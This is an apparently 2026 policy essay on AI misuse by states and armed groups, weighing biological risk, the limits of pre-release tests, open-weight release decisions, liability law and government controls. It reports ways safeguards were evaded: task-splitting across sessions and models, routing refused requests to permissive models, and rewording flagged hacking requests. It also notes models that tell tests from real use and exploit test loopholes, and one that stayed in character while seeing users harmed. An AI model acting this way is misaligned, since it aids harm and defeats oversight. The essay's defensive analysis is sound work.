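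In another exercise, five teams of non-experts planned a biological catastrophe with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. The teams felt the model helped least with acquiring and producing the agent. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the company's threshold for help with new kinds of biological weapon. Anthropic writes that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", so the company restricts what the model will do in biology.

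### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which people used Claude for dual-use research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic withholds the names of the countries and institutions. It says the people involved are working scientists and does not assert that any of them meant harm.

In the first case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed altering a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more harmful. They presented themselves as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. They had reached Claude through a service for life scientists that hid its customers' location, and the service's developer later arranged for another company's more permissive model to answer such requests. Claude later helped edit papers from the project, so the research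 had evidently moved beyond a proposal.

A second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to two of its weakest models, which the company thinks gave mostly clerical help. The plan was at an early stage, though the researcher's group probably had samples of the virus. The third case was the poxvirus grant application drafted through a shared account. Opus 5 produced its hypothesis, experimental design and statistics in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, and the filters did not block the work.

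The other two researchers studied venoms and toxins, mostly for medical purposes such as new painkillers, and both had state support. One of them told Claude to describe certain substances vaguely in progress reports. The filters hardly interfered with either researcher's work. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, and a filter that blocked this work would also block a good deal of medical research.

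Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that scientists in states of concern are doing significant dual-use research and go to some trouble to use American models for it, not as evidence of an imminent threat. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic's Jacob Klein said that users don't openly say they plan to build a biological weapon, and called the situation "incredibly nuanced". He said the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research on the mosquito-borne virus into a weapon, but that such work at a military institution was concerning.

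### A state, a sponsored group and a lone novice

Many sceptics argue that a lack of materials and practical skill still keeps people from making such weapons, and there is historical evidence for this view. In the early 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with trained scientists and plenty of money, tried to make biological weapons and failed, although it later killed people on the Tokyo underground with nerve gas. The Soviet biological programme employed thousands of researchers. Anthropic, which has warned strongly about these risks, also expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now.

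The sceptics are probably right about lone novices, at least in biology. Nearly all the participants in the 2025 trial failed despite having everything they needed, and someone with a subscription and no laboratory would start well behind them. A lone attacker can easily buy a small drone, but not military explosives. Finding a victim requires no materials, so a person who wants to kill a particular official may get more from a model's ability to analyse photographs and posts than from any information it provides about weapons.

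An armed group with a sponsor, by contrast, can get hardware from the sponsor and, like the workshop in Yemen, programming from a model. It still has to test what it builds, and each firing uses up a rocket and may reveal the group's location to enemy aircraft. A sponsor would probably be far more reluctant to share a dangerous virus, which the group might mishandle and which could spread back to the sponsor's own population.

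A state weapons programme already has laboratories, test ranges and specialists, so AI removes fewer obstacles for it than for anyone else, but it can use AI's help immediately. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that experts can use AI agents to test many more biological designs than before. A state could often reach the same result without AI by spending more time and money. If it loses access to one company's model, its researchers may simply switch to another.

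The practical barriers may also weaken. Participants in the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are far less capable than today's, and automation could replace some of the manual skill the participants lacked. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. Someone must still own, supply and maintain such a robot. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

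None of these trials compared how trained biologists perform in the laboratory with and without AI. The sceptical argument is weakest for trained biologists, because they have the practical skill and often a laboratory, and may lack only knowledge from a neighbouring field. There are far fewer such people than potential chatbot users, but a state or a well-funded group could recruit some of them.

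## Why the developer may not foresee the harm

When a developer releases a new model, it has no trial showing how much the model would help a trained biologist in the lab, and it lacks similar evidence for most other kinds of harm. It has to rely on its own tests, the misuse it has already caught and guesses about who its users will be. If a hostile actor later uses the model against a state, the developer may say that nobody could have foreseen it. That is sometimes true of the particular attack, but it is much harder to believe about the general kind of attack.

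### What tests before release miss

A test shows what a model did for one team of testers, with the tools, computing power and time that team had. Whoever gets the model later may have more of all three.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at AISI, measured how much AI models' test results depend on computing power. They gave OpenAI and Anthropic models larger token budgets than testers usually allow and let the models keep submitting new answers to the same problem.

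| Test | Largest usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks done by typed commands) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
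| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. Extra computing made almost no difference to software repairs or medical conversations, so tests with a small computing budget aren't always misleading. But testers can only find out which tasks are affected by running them with the larger budget.

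Hacking performance improved when models could use more tokens. On 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models AISI tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On AISI's 32-step simulated attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The scores therefore understate what a patient attacker with money could get from the same models. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually make better use of large token budgets, so a test that keeps the same small budget every year will miss more of what models can do each time.

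The hacking tests included feedback on whether an attempt had succeeded, which helps a model that keeps trying. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised scores by 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points without it. A hacker usually gets this kind of feedback because a break-in either works or fails. Someone planning a biological experiment may have to wait weeks for it, so repeated attempts probably help less there.

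Further training can change a model even more. Z.ai more than doubled its score on browser exploits in about two months by retraining the base model behind GLM-5.2. Davidson, Denain and colleagues had described the general problem three years earlier in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They reviewed cheap improvements made to a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. For each one, they asked how much more computing the main training would have needed to produce the same gain. If an improved model trained with computing power C performs as well as an unimproved model trained with C′, the gain is C′/C.

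Most of the improvements to trained models that Davidson and colleagues studied helped more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase would have. In one example, researchers taught a small model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, using about 0.1% as much computing as its original training. It then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate, and many of the gains applied only to narrow tasks. The specific techniques are now routine, but their main recommendation is still useful. They advise developers to leave a safety buffer by taking precautions while a model still tests below the level they consider dangerous.

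Models can also behave differently when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

Testers may have less time as well. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, whereas the evaluation group METR had three weeks with GPT-5 before its release. The two periods are not strictly comparable, since OpenAI may have tested GPT-5 itself for longer. Still, three weeks is a short time to discover what thousands of determined users might do with a model over the following year.

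### Assurances that expire

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found them "well below" the point at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company gave them fairly light safeguards, aimed mostly at stopping novices from recreating known weapons. In September 2026 it wrote that the evidence about its current models was no longer certain and that it could not give the same assurance about them.

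In roughly a year, the answer to whether Anthropic's newest models had crossed the threshold went from clear to unclear. A ministry that read the 2025 finding and decided that AI was not yet a biological concern would have had to revisit that decision almost at once. The change doesn't show that the newer models have crossed the threshold, or that Anthropic was wrong in 2025, because the earlier finding may still be true of the earlier models.

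A company that runs its own service can tighten its filters, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, but a company that has published a model's weights can't. People can also connect a published model to better software or retrain it with methods that didn't exist when the developer tested it. The test results then describe an earlier version than the one the most dangerous users run.

### Requests that look harmless

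A filter that checks one request at a time can't detect a plan spread across 50 requests. An Iranian user who was building software to spy on people inside Iran asked Claude for openly malicious tools, and Claude refused nine out of ten of those requests. The user also divided projects into pieces that looked like ordinary web development, and Anthropic admits that its safeguards worked less consistently when those pieces came in later, smaller sessions.

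Some pieces of a harmful project look innocent even to a careful reader. The Moscow procurement manager who evaded European trade controls wanted German-made magnetic sensors, supposedly for civilian biomedical work. Anthropic found this kind of activity particularly hard to identify because it consists of price enquiries, tender documents and searches for suppliers. Thousands of honest purchasing departments send similar requests every day.

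A fraud that threatened no state shows the difficulty. A Chinese studio ran more than 4,700 AI personalities on dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and in two weeks they talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions read like those for an ordinary role-playing companion. According to Anthropic, nobody could have seen the deception or the charges from a single conversation. In a few sampled cases, Claude recognized in its reasoning that the person it was talking to was being harmed, but it stayed in character. Better judgement by the model might therefore have helped a little, but someone had to look at many accounts together to find the whole scheme.

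In dual-use science, even complete records may not show what the work is for. One project's grant application proposed making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, but its later papers emphasised the functions the virus had lost. Scientists also may not know the purpose of their own work. Most researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive work, and some learned the truth only after promotion. If researchers like these told an AI developer why they wanted its model, their answer would be honest but wrong.

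### Projects spread over several providers

The dating studio used Claude for conversation, a small model from another provider to suggest replies for its human workers, and a separate model to make pictures. Each provider could see only its own part. The other companies could act on their parts only after Anthropic contacted them.

A user can also divide work among models according to what each will refuse. The covert service for virologists sent sensitive questions to another company's model. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the service's developer described the job as a fix for excessive refusals. An automated test then checked that no question Claude would normally refuse still reached Claude. Anthropic's filters had worked, but as a result Anthropic received only the less suspicious traffic and could no longer see the rest.

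Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt tested this kind of division in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They gave the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a strong, well-guarded model and the remaining parts to a weak model with few safeguards. Together, the two models completed malicious tasks far more often than either did alone. A developer that tests only its own model therefore tests only one component of what an attacker might use. It could add existing open-weight models to its tests, but not models that its rivals have yet to release.

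### Recipients who pass things on

A developer that knows its customers may still not know whom they supply. A consultant built a surveillance system with Claude, and Mali's state intelligence service received it without needing an Anthropic account. Finished tools can change hands several more times, as the Coruna exploits did.

Access to a model can also be stolen and resold. Companies accidentally leave access keys in public code, phone apps and websites, where thieves constantly search for them. The thieves sell the keys to brokers, who supply resellers, and some resellers supply hackers. One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to another model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic log-ins, which the group sold to other resellers. When access is resold like this, Anthropic can have checked only the original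 account holder.

### Attention to the strongest model

Anthropic puts its strictest public safeguards on Fable, but almost all the misuse in its September report involved weaker models. This is partly because the safeguards worked, as they kept the bird flu researcher from using the models that could have helped most.

The figures are also less striking than they seem. Fable went on sale only in the last few months of the period the report covers, so users had little time to misuse it and investigators had little time to notice. Most people couldn't use Mythos at all.

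An attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the job. Opus models helped to draft the poxvirus proposal and run break-ins, and many of the surveillance systems required only competent programming. A model's rank in the developer's range also doesn't reliably predict what it can do. In Anthropic's drone tests, Opus 5 hit a parked car more often than either Mythos model. A developer that concentrates its tests and investigators on its top models may fail to foresee harm from another model it has been selling for months.

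### The unilateralist's curse

Better tests would reduce these mistakes, but some would remain, and they matter more when several developers can each make the same irreversible decision. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take some step alone, and each independently estimates whether it would do good. If the step is harmful, it will still be taken if just one member wrongly judges it to be good. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, released some there after deciding that "a few rabbits could do little harm", and their descendants devastated large areas of farmland.

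Suppose that n developers each have a similar model and consider publishing its weights. Let V be the true value of publication, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each developer's estimate is V plus a random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, then the probability that one developer mistakes a harmful release for a good one is

p = 1 − F(−V).

If the errors are independent, all n developers hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

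1 − (1 − p)^n.

If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, then p = 1 − F(1), or about 0.16, so a single developer makes the right decision 84% of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 0.58, and with ten it is 0.82. The chance rises because more developers could make the mistake, even though none of them is more careless or selfish than before.

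A more harmful release is less likely to be published. If V is −2, p falls to about 0.02, and the chance that at least one of five developers publishes is 0.11. The curse therefore applies most strongly to moderately harmful releases, about which sensible people disagree.

Real developers' errors are correlated because developers use many of the same public tests and read the same research, so they tend to overlook the same things. The table keeps V at −1 and shows what happens if half of the variance in each developer's error is shared by all developers, and what happens if they also pool their estimates and follow the average.

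| Developers | Each decides alone, independent errors | Each decides alone, errors half shared | Group follows the average, independent errors | Group follows the average, errors half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.54 | Under 0.001 | 0.09 |

Shared errors weaken the curse, because ten developers who think alike have fewer separate chances to make a mistake. If their errors were identical, the probability would stay at 0.16 however many developers there were. But shared errors also make conferring less useful, since nobody can correct a mistake that everyone has made. If every developer tests with too small a budget, comparing results will only make them more confident. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) add in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that general optimism raises the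 risk even when there is only one decision-maker.

The developers could also vote. With five developers and independent errors, a majority would wrongly approve the release about 3% of the time. If they can't communicate, each could require a larger expected benefit before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if harmful and beneficial releases are equally common, each of four developers should publish only when it estimates the value at more than 1, rather than 0. In the example with V at −1, the higher threshold would reduce the chance of publication from about 0.50 to 0.09. The higher threshold would also prevent some good releases.

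None of these remedies works on a developer that ignores other developers. Discussing why a model is dangerous could reveal how to misuse it, and competitors have commercial reasons to keep their results private. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight AI, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should publish advanced models, so for now each developer largely decides for itself.

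The model assumes that everyone wants the common good, but a developer may publish to win customers even if it expects some harm to others. The model also treats release decisions as separate, although each release changes the next developer's calculation. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI approved its gpt-oss models partly because they were behind the best closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. When developers judge a release by its marginal risk, a release by the most optimistic developer makes it easier for more cautious ones to justify their own.

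Some people reject the idea that unilateral action is a problem. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice. Many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to colleagues with the same security clearance. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that earlier societies may have been so conformist that they benefited from a little rashness.

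The objection is a good reason not to let a committee of developers veto every new idea. It has less force for model weights, because nobody can recall them once they are published. A developer that withholds a model for six months can still publish it if the delay proves too cautious.

### The kind of harm and the particular harm

Anthropic could hardly have predicted the rocket test in northern Yemen, but its usage policy prohibited designing weapons, so it had probably considered that kind of misuse. In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had already described attacks with drones and automated hacking.

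The obstacles to foreseeing harm are now well known, because developers have seen users split up their work, resell access and retrain published models. A developer in late 2026 may not know which of these will happen to its next model, or when, but it has good reason to expect several. It can plan for them without predicting any particular attack, just as a chemical company can fence its tanks without knowing who might try to break in.

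Developers may still be unable to foresee some kinds of harm. A model might discover a method of attack that no specialist had considered, or products that are harmless on their own might together do something that none of their makers had thought to test. A developer has a stronger excuse in these cases, but it weakens each time another developer publishes a similar finding. The excuse doesn't cover stolen keys or sham customers, which are familiar problems for other online businesses.

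### Commercial reasons not to look

Thorough testing costs money and delays a launch. If testers find a problem, the developer may have to wait longer, add safeguards that annoy paying customers or abandon the release. A developer that doesn't look for problems can release the system in good faith and has fewer risks to report. This can happen without anyone deciding to hide anything, for example when a manager gives the testers only three weeks and a modest computing budget.

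Testing of open-weight models is especially thin. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026), a RAND study, reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one had undergone all four kinds of evaluation the study recommends for open weights, and most had undergone none. The standard is the study's own, and some developers may have run tests they never published, though the public has no way to know.

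Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. For example, a developer's internal memo warning that its model could help someone attack a water company would be valuable evidence if that company sued. Careful public promises can also help plaintiffs. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, warned businesses in 2026 that plaintiffs may present a company's own AI policies as a duty it set for itself and failed to meet.

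Developers also have incentives to look for harm and disclose it. Anthropic published its misuse cases even though doing so embarrassed it and gave future plaintiffs evidence of what it knew. A reputation for care helps a developer sell AI to banks and governments, and engineers may refuse to work for a company that seems reckless. Delaney and colleagues also describe laws in California and New York that require frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to follow them. But the laws set no minimum standard for these plans, so a developer that would rather not look closely can write an undemanding one.

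### Negligence and misuse by third parties

In English and American law, the main legal claim for harm caused by carelessness is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on English law, sees no reason in principle why these rules can't apply to harm involving AI, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Courts ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, so a developer can't escape liability merely by avoiding thinking about the harm.

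It can be hard to hold a developer liable for harm that a hostile user chose to do, because courts are often reluctant to blame one party for another's deliberate wrongdoing. But they make exceptions. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), young offenders escaped while their supervisors slept, then damaged a nearby yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty, since escaping prisoners were likely to cause this sort of damage. Similarly, the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential American summary of the law, says that a third party's crime doesn't remove the defendant's liability if the chance of that crime is what makes the defendant's conduct careless.

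By that reasoning, a developer that left weights on an unprotected server might be liable for what the thief did with them. But American courts sometimes reject claims against those who carelessly enabled a crime, even when the crime was foreseeable, and states have differed in how they treat the misuse of guns. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects similar disagreement over AI, with some courts treating misuse as an intervening cause that breaks the link between the defendant and the harm, and others treating it as foreseeable.

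Much may depend on how broadly a court describes the event. The claimant will say that the developer should have foreseen a cyberattack on infrastructure, and the developer will answer that it couldn't have foreseen a stolen hospital key, two resellers, a second company's model and a pumping station. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) argues that courts should favour the broader description when autonomous AI agents injure people. The proposal is mainly about duty, which a claimant must establish before a court considers the details of the developer's conduct. Courts would accept in general that such agents can cause physical injury through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, but they would still examine the facts of each case to decide whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote.

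Abungu argues that developers chose to build systems they don't understand because those systems perform better, so they shouldn't benefit from being surprised by what the systems do. A developer could object that nobody knows how to build an equally capable model that people can fully understand, so the only real alternative was not to build one. But a company can decide not to sell something it can't predict, so the objection doesn't quite answer the point. Abungu's argument is weaker for deliberate misuse, where the harm often comes from a model doing what its user asked.

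Other scholars reach similar conclusions through different reasoning. According to Abungu, Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific injury. Maarten Herbosch thinks ordinary negligence law needs only limited changes, provided that a reasonable developer could have foreseen the category of harm. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues are less sure how courts will decide. Ramakrishnan would let a case reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model behaves much as a criminal would, or clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safety. A claimant might argue that a model that helps plan an attack fails to meet those expectations, but a developer whose filters stopped nine out of ten requests would have a serious counterargument.

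The early lawsuits over these models give limited guidance. Several concern people who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a mother's claims over her son's death to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The person harmed in that case was the user, and no hostile third party was involved.

Before a court considered foreseeability, the victim of a state-backed attack would also need to show which model the attackers used, although they may have used several and kept no records that a court could obtain. If the developer had published the weights from another country, a judgment might be impossible to enforce. And if the attack did enough damage, the developer might not be able to pay for it. A company can lose no more than it owns, so even certain liability gives it too little reason to guard against a disaster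 that would cost far more.

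## Limits on access, government controls and preparation

A lawsuit can begin only after an attack has done its damage, but developers and governments can act earlier by restricting who uses a model or what crosses a border. They can also prepare likely targets so that an attack does less harm, whoever attempts it.

| Measure | What it can stop | Routes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Release to chosen partners only | Sign-ups by strangers and sham customers | Theft, careless partners, a similar model from another developer |
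| Verification of users in risky fields | A hacker who merely claims to be a security tester | Stolen log-ins, weaker models, open-weight models |
| Government tests before release | The launch of a domestic model with poor safeguards | Models from countries outside the scheme |
| Export controls on chips | Large-scale training by companies in a barred country | Smuggling, chips rented abroad, jobs that need few chips |
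| Export controls on models | Lawful sales and service to foreign customers | Published weights, false identities |
| Legal duties to secure weights | Some thefts and leaks | Publication, disguised customers, distillation |
| Patching and stronger infrastructure | Attacks on known weaknesses, with or without AI | Old equipment that nobody updates |
| Screening of DNA orders | Purchases of dangerous sequences from careful suppliers | Suppliers that don't screen, laboratories that already have samples |

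### Chosen partners and verified users

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 because it thought Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says the aim is to give a head start to the people who defend the world's most important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the programme began with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency joined, and that within weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

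After someone finds a flaw, someone has to confirm it, tell the software's maker and wait for a repair, and then every customer has to install the repair. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls these later steps the bottleneck. Mythos can write some of the repairs, and partners use it to check new software before release, but neither helps customers who don't install updates.

The head start was also short. Less than five months after Glasswing began, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at writing attacks in Anthropic's tests. Members of an online forum had already gained unauthorised access through a contractor on the programme's first day.

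Verified-user programmes are a less drastic version of the same idea. The developer sells the model widely but reserves its most dangerous abilities for people who have proved who they are. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said when it announced the wide release of its Astra model that the model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that trusted testers would get the strongest abilities first. Anthropic still offers its Mythos models only to vetted organisations, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports that one of these models has improved in biology as well as hacking.

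*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a case that suggests what verification could add. A young man in Addis Ababa used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He wasn't very skilled, and researchers learned his name because he edited his CV on the hacked server he was attacking from. He told the models that the companies had authorised the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on.

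Uren concludes that nobody can tell a criminal from a legitimate tester without knowing the user's intent. A developer can't check intent, but it can ask testers to name the company that hired them and to prove it. This man would have had no proof. However, he could now get the same help from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a user's own computer. Verification is therefore useful only for abilities that open models still lack. It also does little to stop a qualified scientist at a military institute, who may pass every identity check.

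### Chips and models at the border

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chips are easier to control than software because few companies can make them and each one is a physical object that somebody has to ship. The controls make it slower and more expensive to train a leading model or serve one to millions of people, but they barely affect a criminal gang, which can rent a few chips by the hour.

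Even a state-sized buyer can get around export controls on chips. Companies can rent chips in a third country, and buyers can also turn to smugglers. In December 2025 the Department of Justice described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. The strength of the controls also depends on trade policy. The same day, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers a more powerful chip than before in return for a quarter of the revenue.

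Controls on models have a shorter history. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights. A government can't license the export of a file that anyone can already download, and the exemption reflects that basic difficulty. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

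American law may also limit any attempt to stop the publication of model weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is unclear whether the same applies to weights, which no person writes and hardly anyone can read. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) advises building speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) thinks recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Even a ban that survived in court would bind only American publishers, and most of the strongest open models come from China.

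### What the US government did in June 2026

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to create a framework under which developers would voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. A clause in the order bars its use as authority for mandatory licensing. The order also told agencies to strengthen government networks and critical infrastructure. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls it the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. Some people had pushed for a compulsory scheme, but David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, secured a voluntary one and the short access window, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

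Ten days later, before the framework existed, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, as described in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy*. Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which was on general sale, and got it to do hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. The department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

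Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do what the researchers had shown, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. A White House official told Politico anonymously that the government had spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate before turning to export controls. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days, but Mythos 5 went only to approved American organisations. The company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

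The order was poorly matched to the problem. An American criminal could have used the same trick as a foreign one, while a hospital abroad with no interest in hacking lost access to the model. The Atlantic Council objects that export controls normally target a particular use, such as developing a weapon, whereas this order covered every use by an entire class of people. Still, the government was able to make a dangerous model unavailable within hours, which it could not have done with GLM-5.3 once Z.ai had published the weights.

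Next, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. According to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk intelligence firm RANE, OpenAI called this the best way to reach a wider release but did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". RANE warns that such limits could help Chinese rivals. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had done no preparatory work and now had an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models, the business site PYMNTS reports.

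### A licensing system nobody has published

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis in Lawfare, lists basic questions that outsiders still can't answer, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to American allies, whose hospitals and power companies face the same attackers.

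*De facto* seems a fair description, because a developer that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product knows the possible consequences of refusing a voluntary request. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as part of a style of government that relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rules.

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published on Axios on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article doesn't name the models. VandeHei approves of the effort and notes that no other federal agency has the technical skill to test leading models for such dangers.

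Some of this should stay secret, because a published list of what a model can break would help attackers, but that reason doesn't extend to the rules themselves. If the rules are secret, a start-up can't design its safeguards to meet them, and voters can't tell whether officials are blocking dangerous models or favouring friendly companies. Secret approval also gives the executive early and perhaps exclusive use of the strongest models, which is one of the conditions that Davidson and colleagues feared could enable a coup. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to set a public process by law, because a later president could easily undo the current executive measure.

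The scheme also depends on developers' cooperation. American and British officials tested Kimi K3 before its release, but they had no power over whether Moonshot published it.

### The European duty to protect models

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and the Act's preamble mentions leaks and theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The duty took effect in August 2025. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

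The Act doesn't define "adequate". Under a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, developers should say which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. This minimum is close to RAND's level 3, so a developer could comply and still be unable to keep out a top intelligence service. The code exempts models less capable than one whose weights are already public, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from them. But it also means that each strong open release can exempt more closed models.

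Article 55 protects the weights of a developer that wants to keep them private, but it doesn't forbid publishing them and can't protect them once they are published.

### Patching, infrastructure and DNA orders

On 22 June 2026, during the Fable shutdown, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) jointly warned that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) asks company leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security fixes faster, replace equipment that its makers no longer support, tighten log-in controls, and rehearse their response to a break-in.

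The agencies admit that their advice is not new, but it addresses the familiar weaknesses behind most recent attacks. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, repeated that defenders had "a limited window", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell both the models that create the danger and the tools that defend against it, which is a reason to discount their sales pitch, but the agencies had given the same advice two months earlier.

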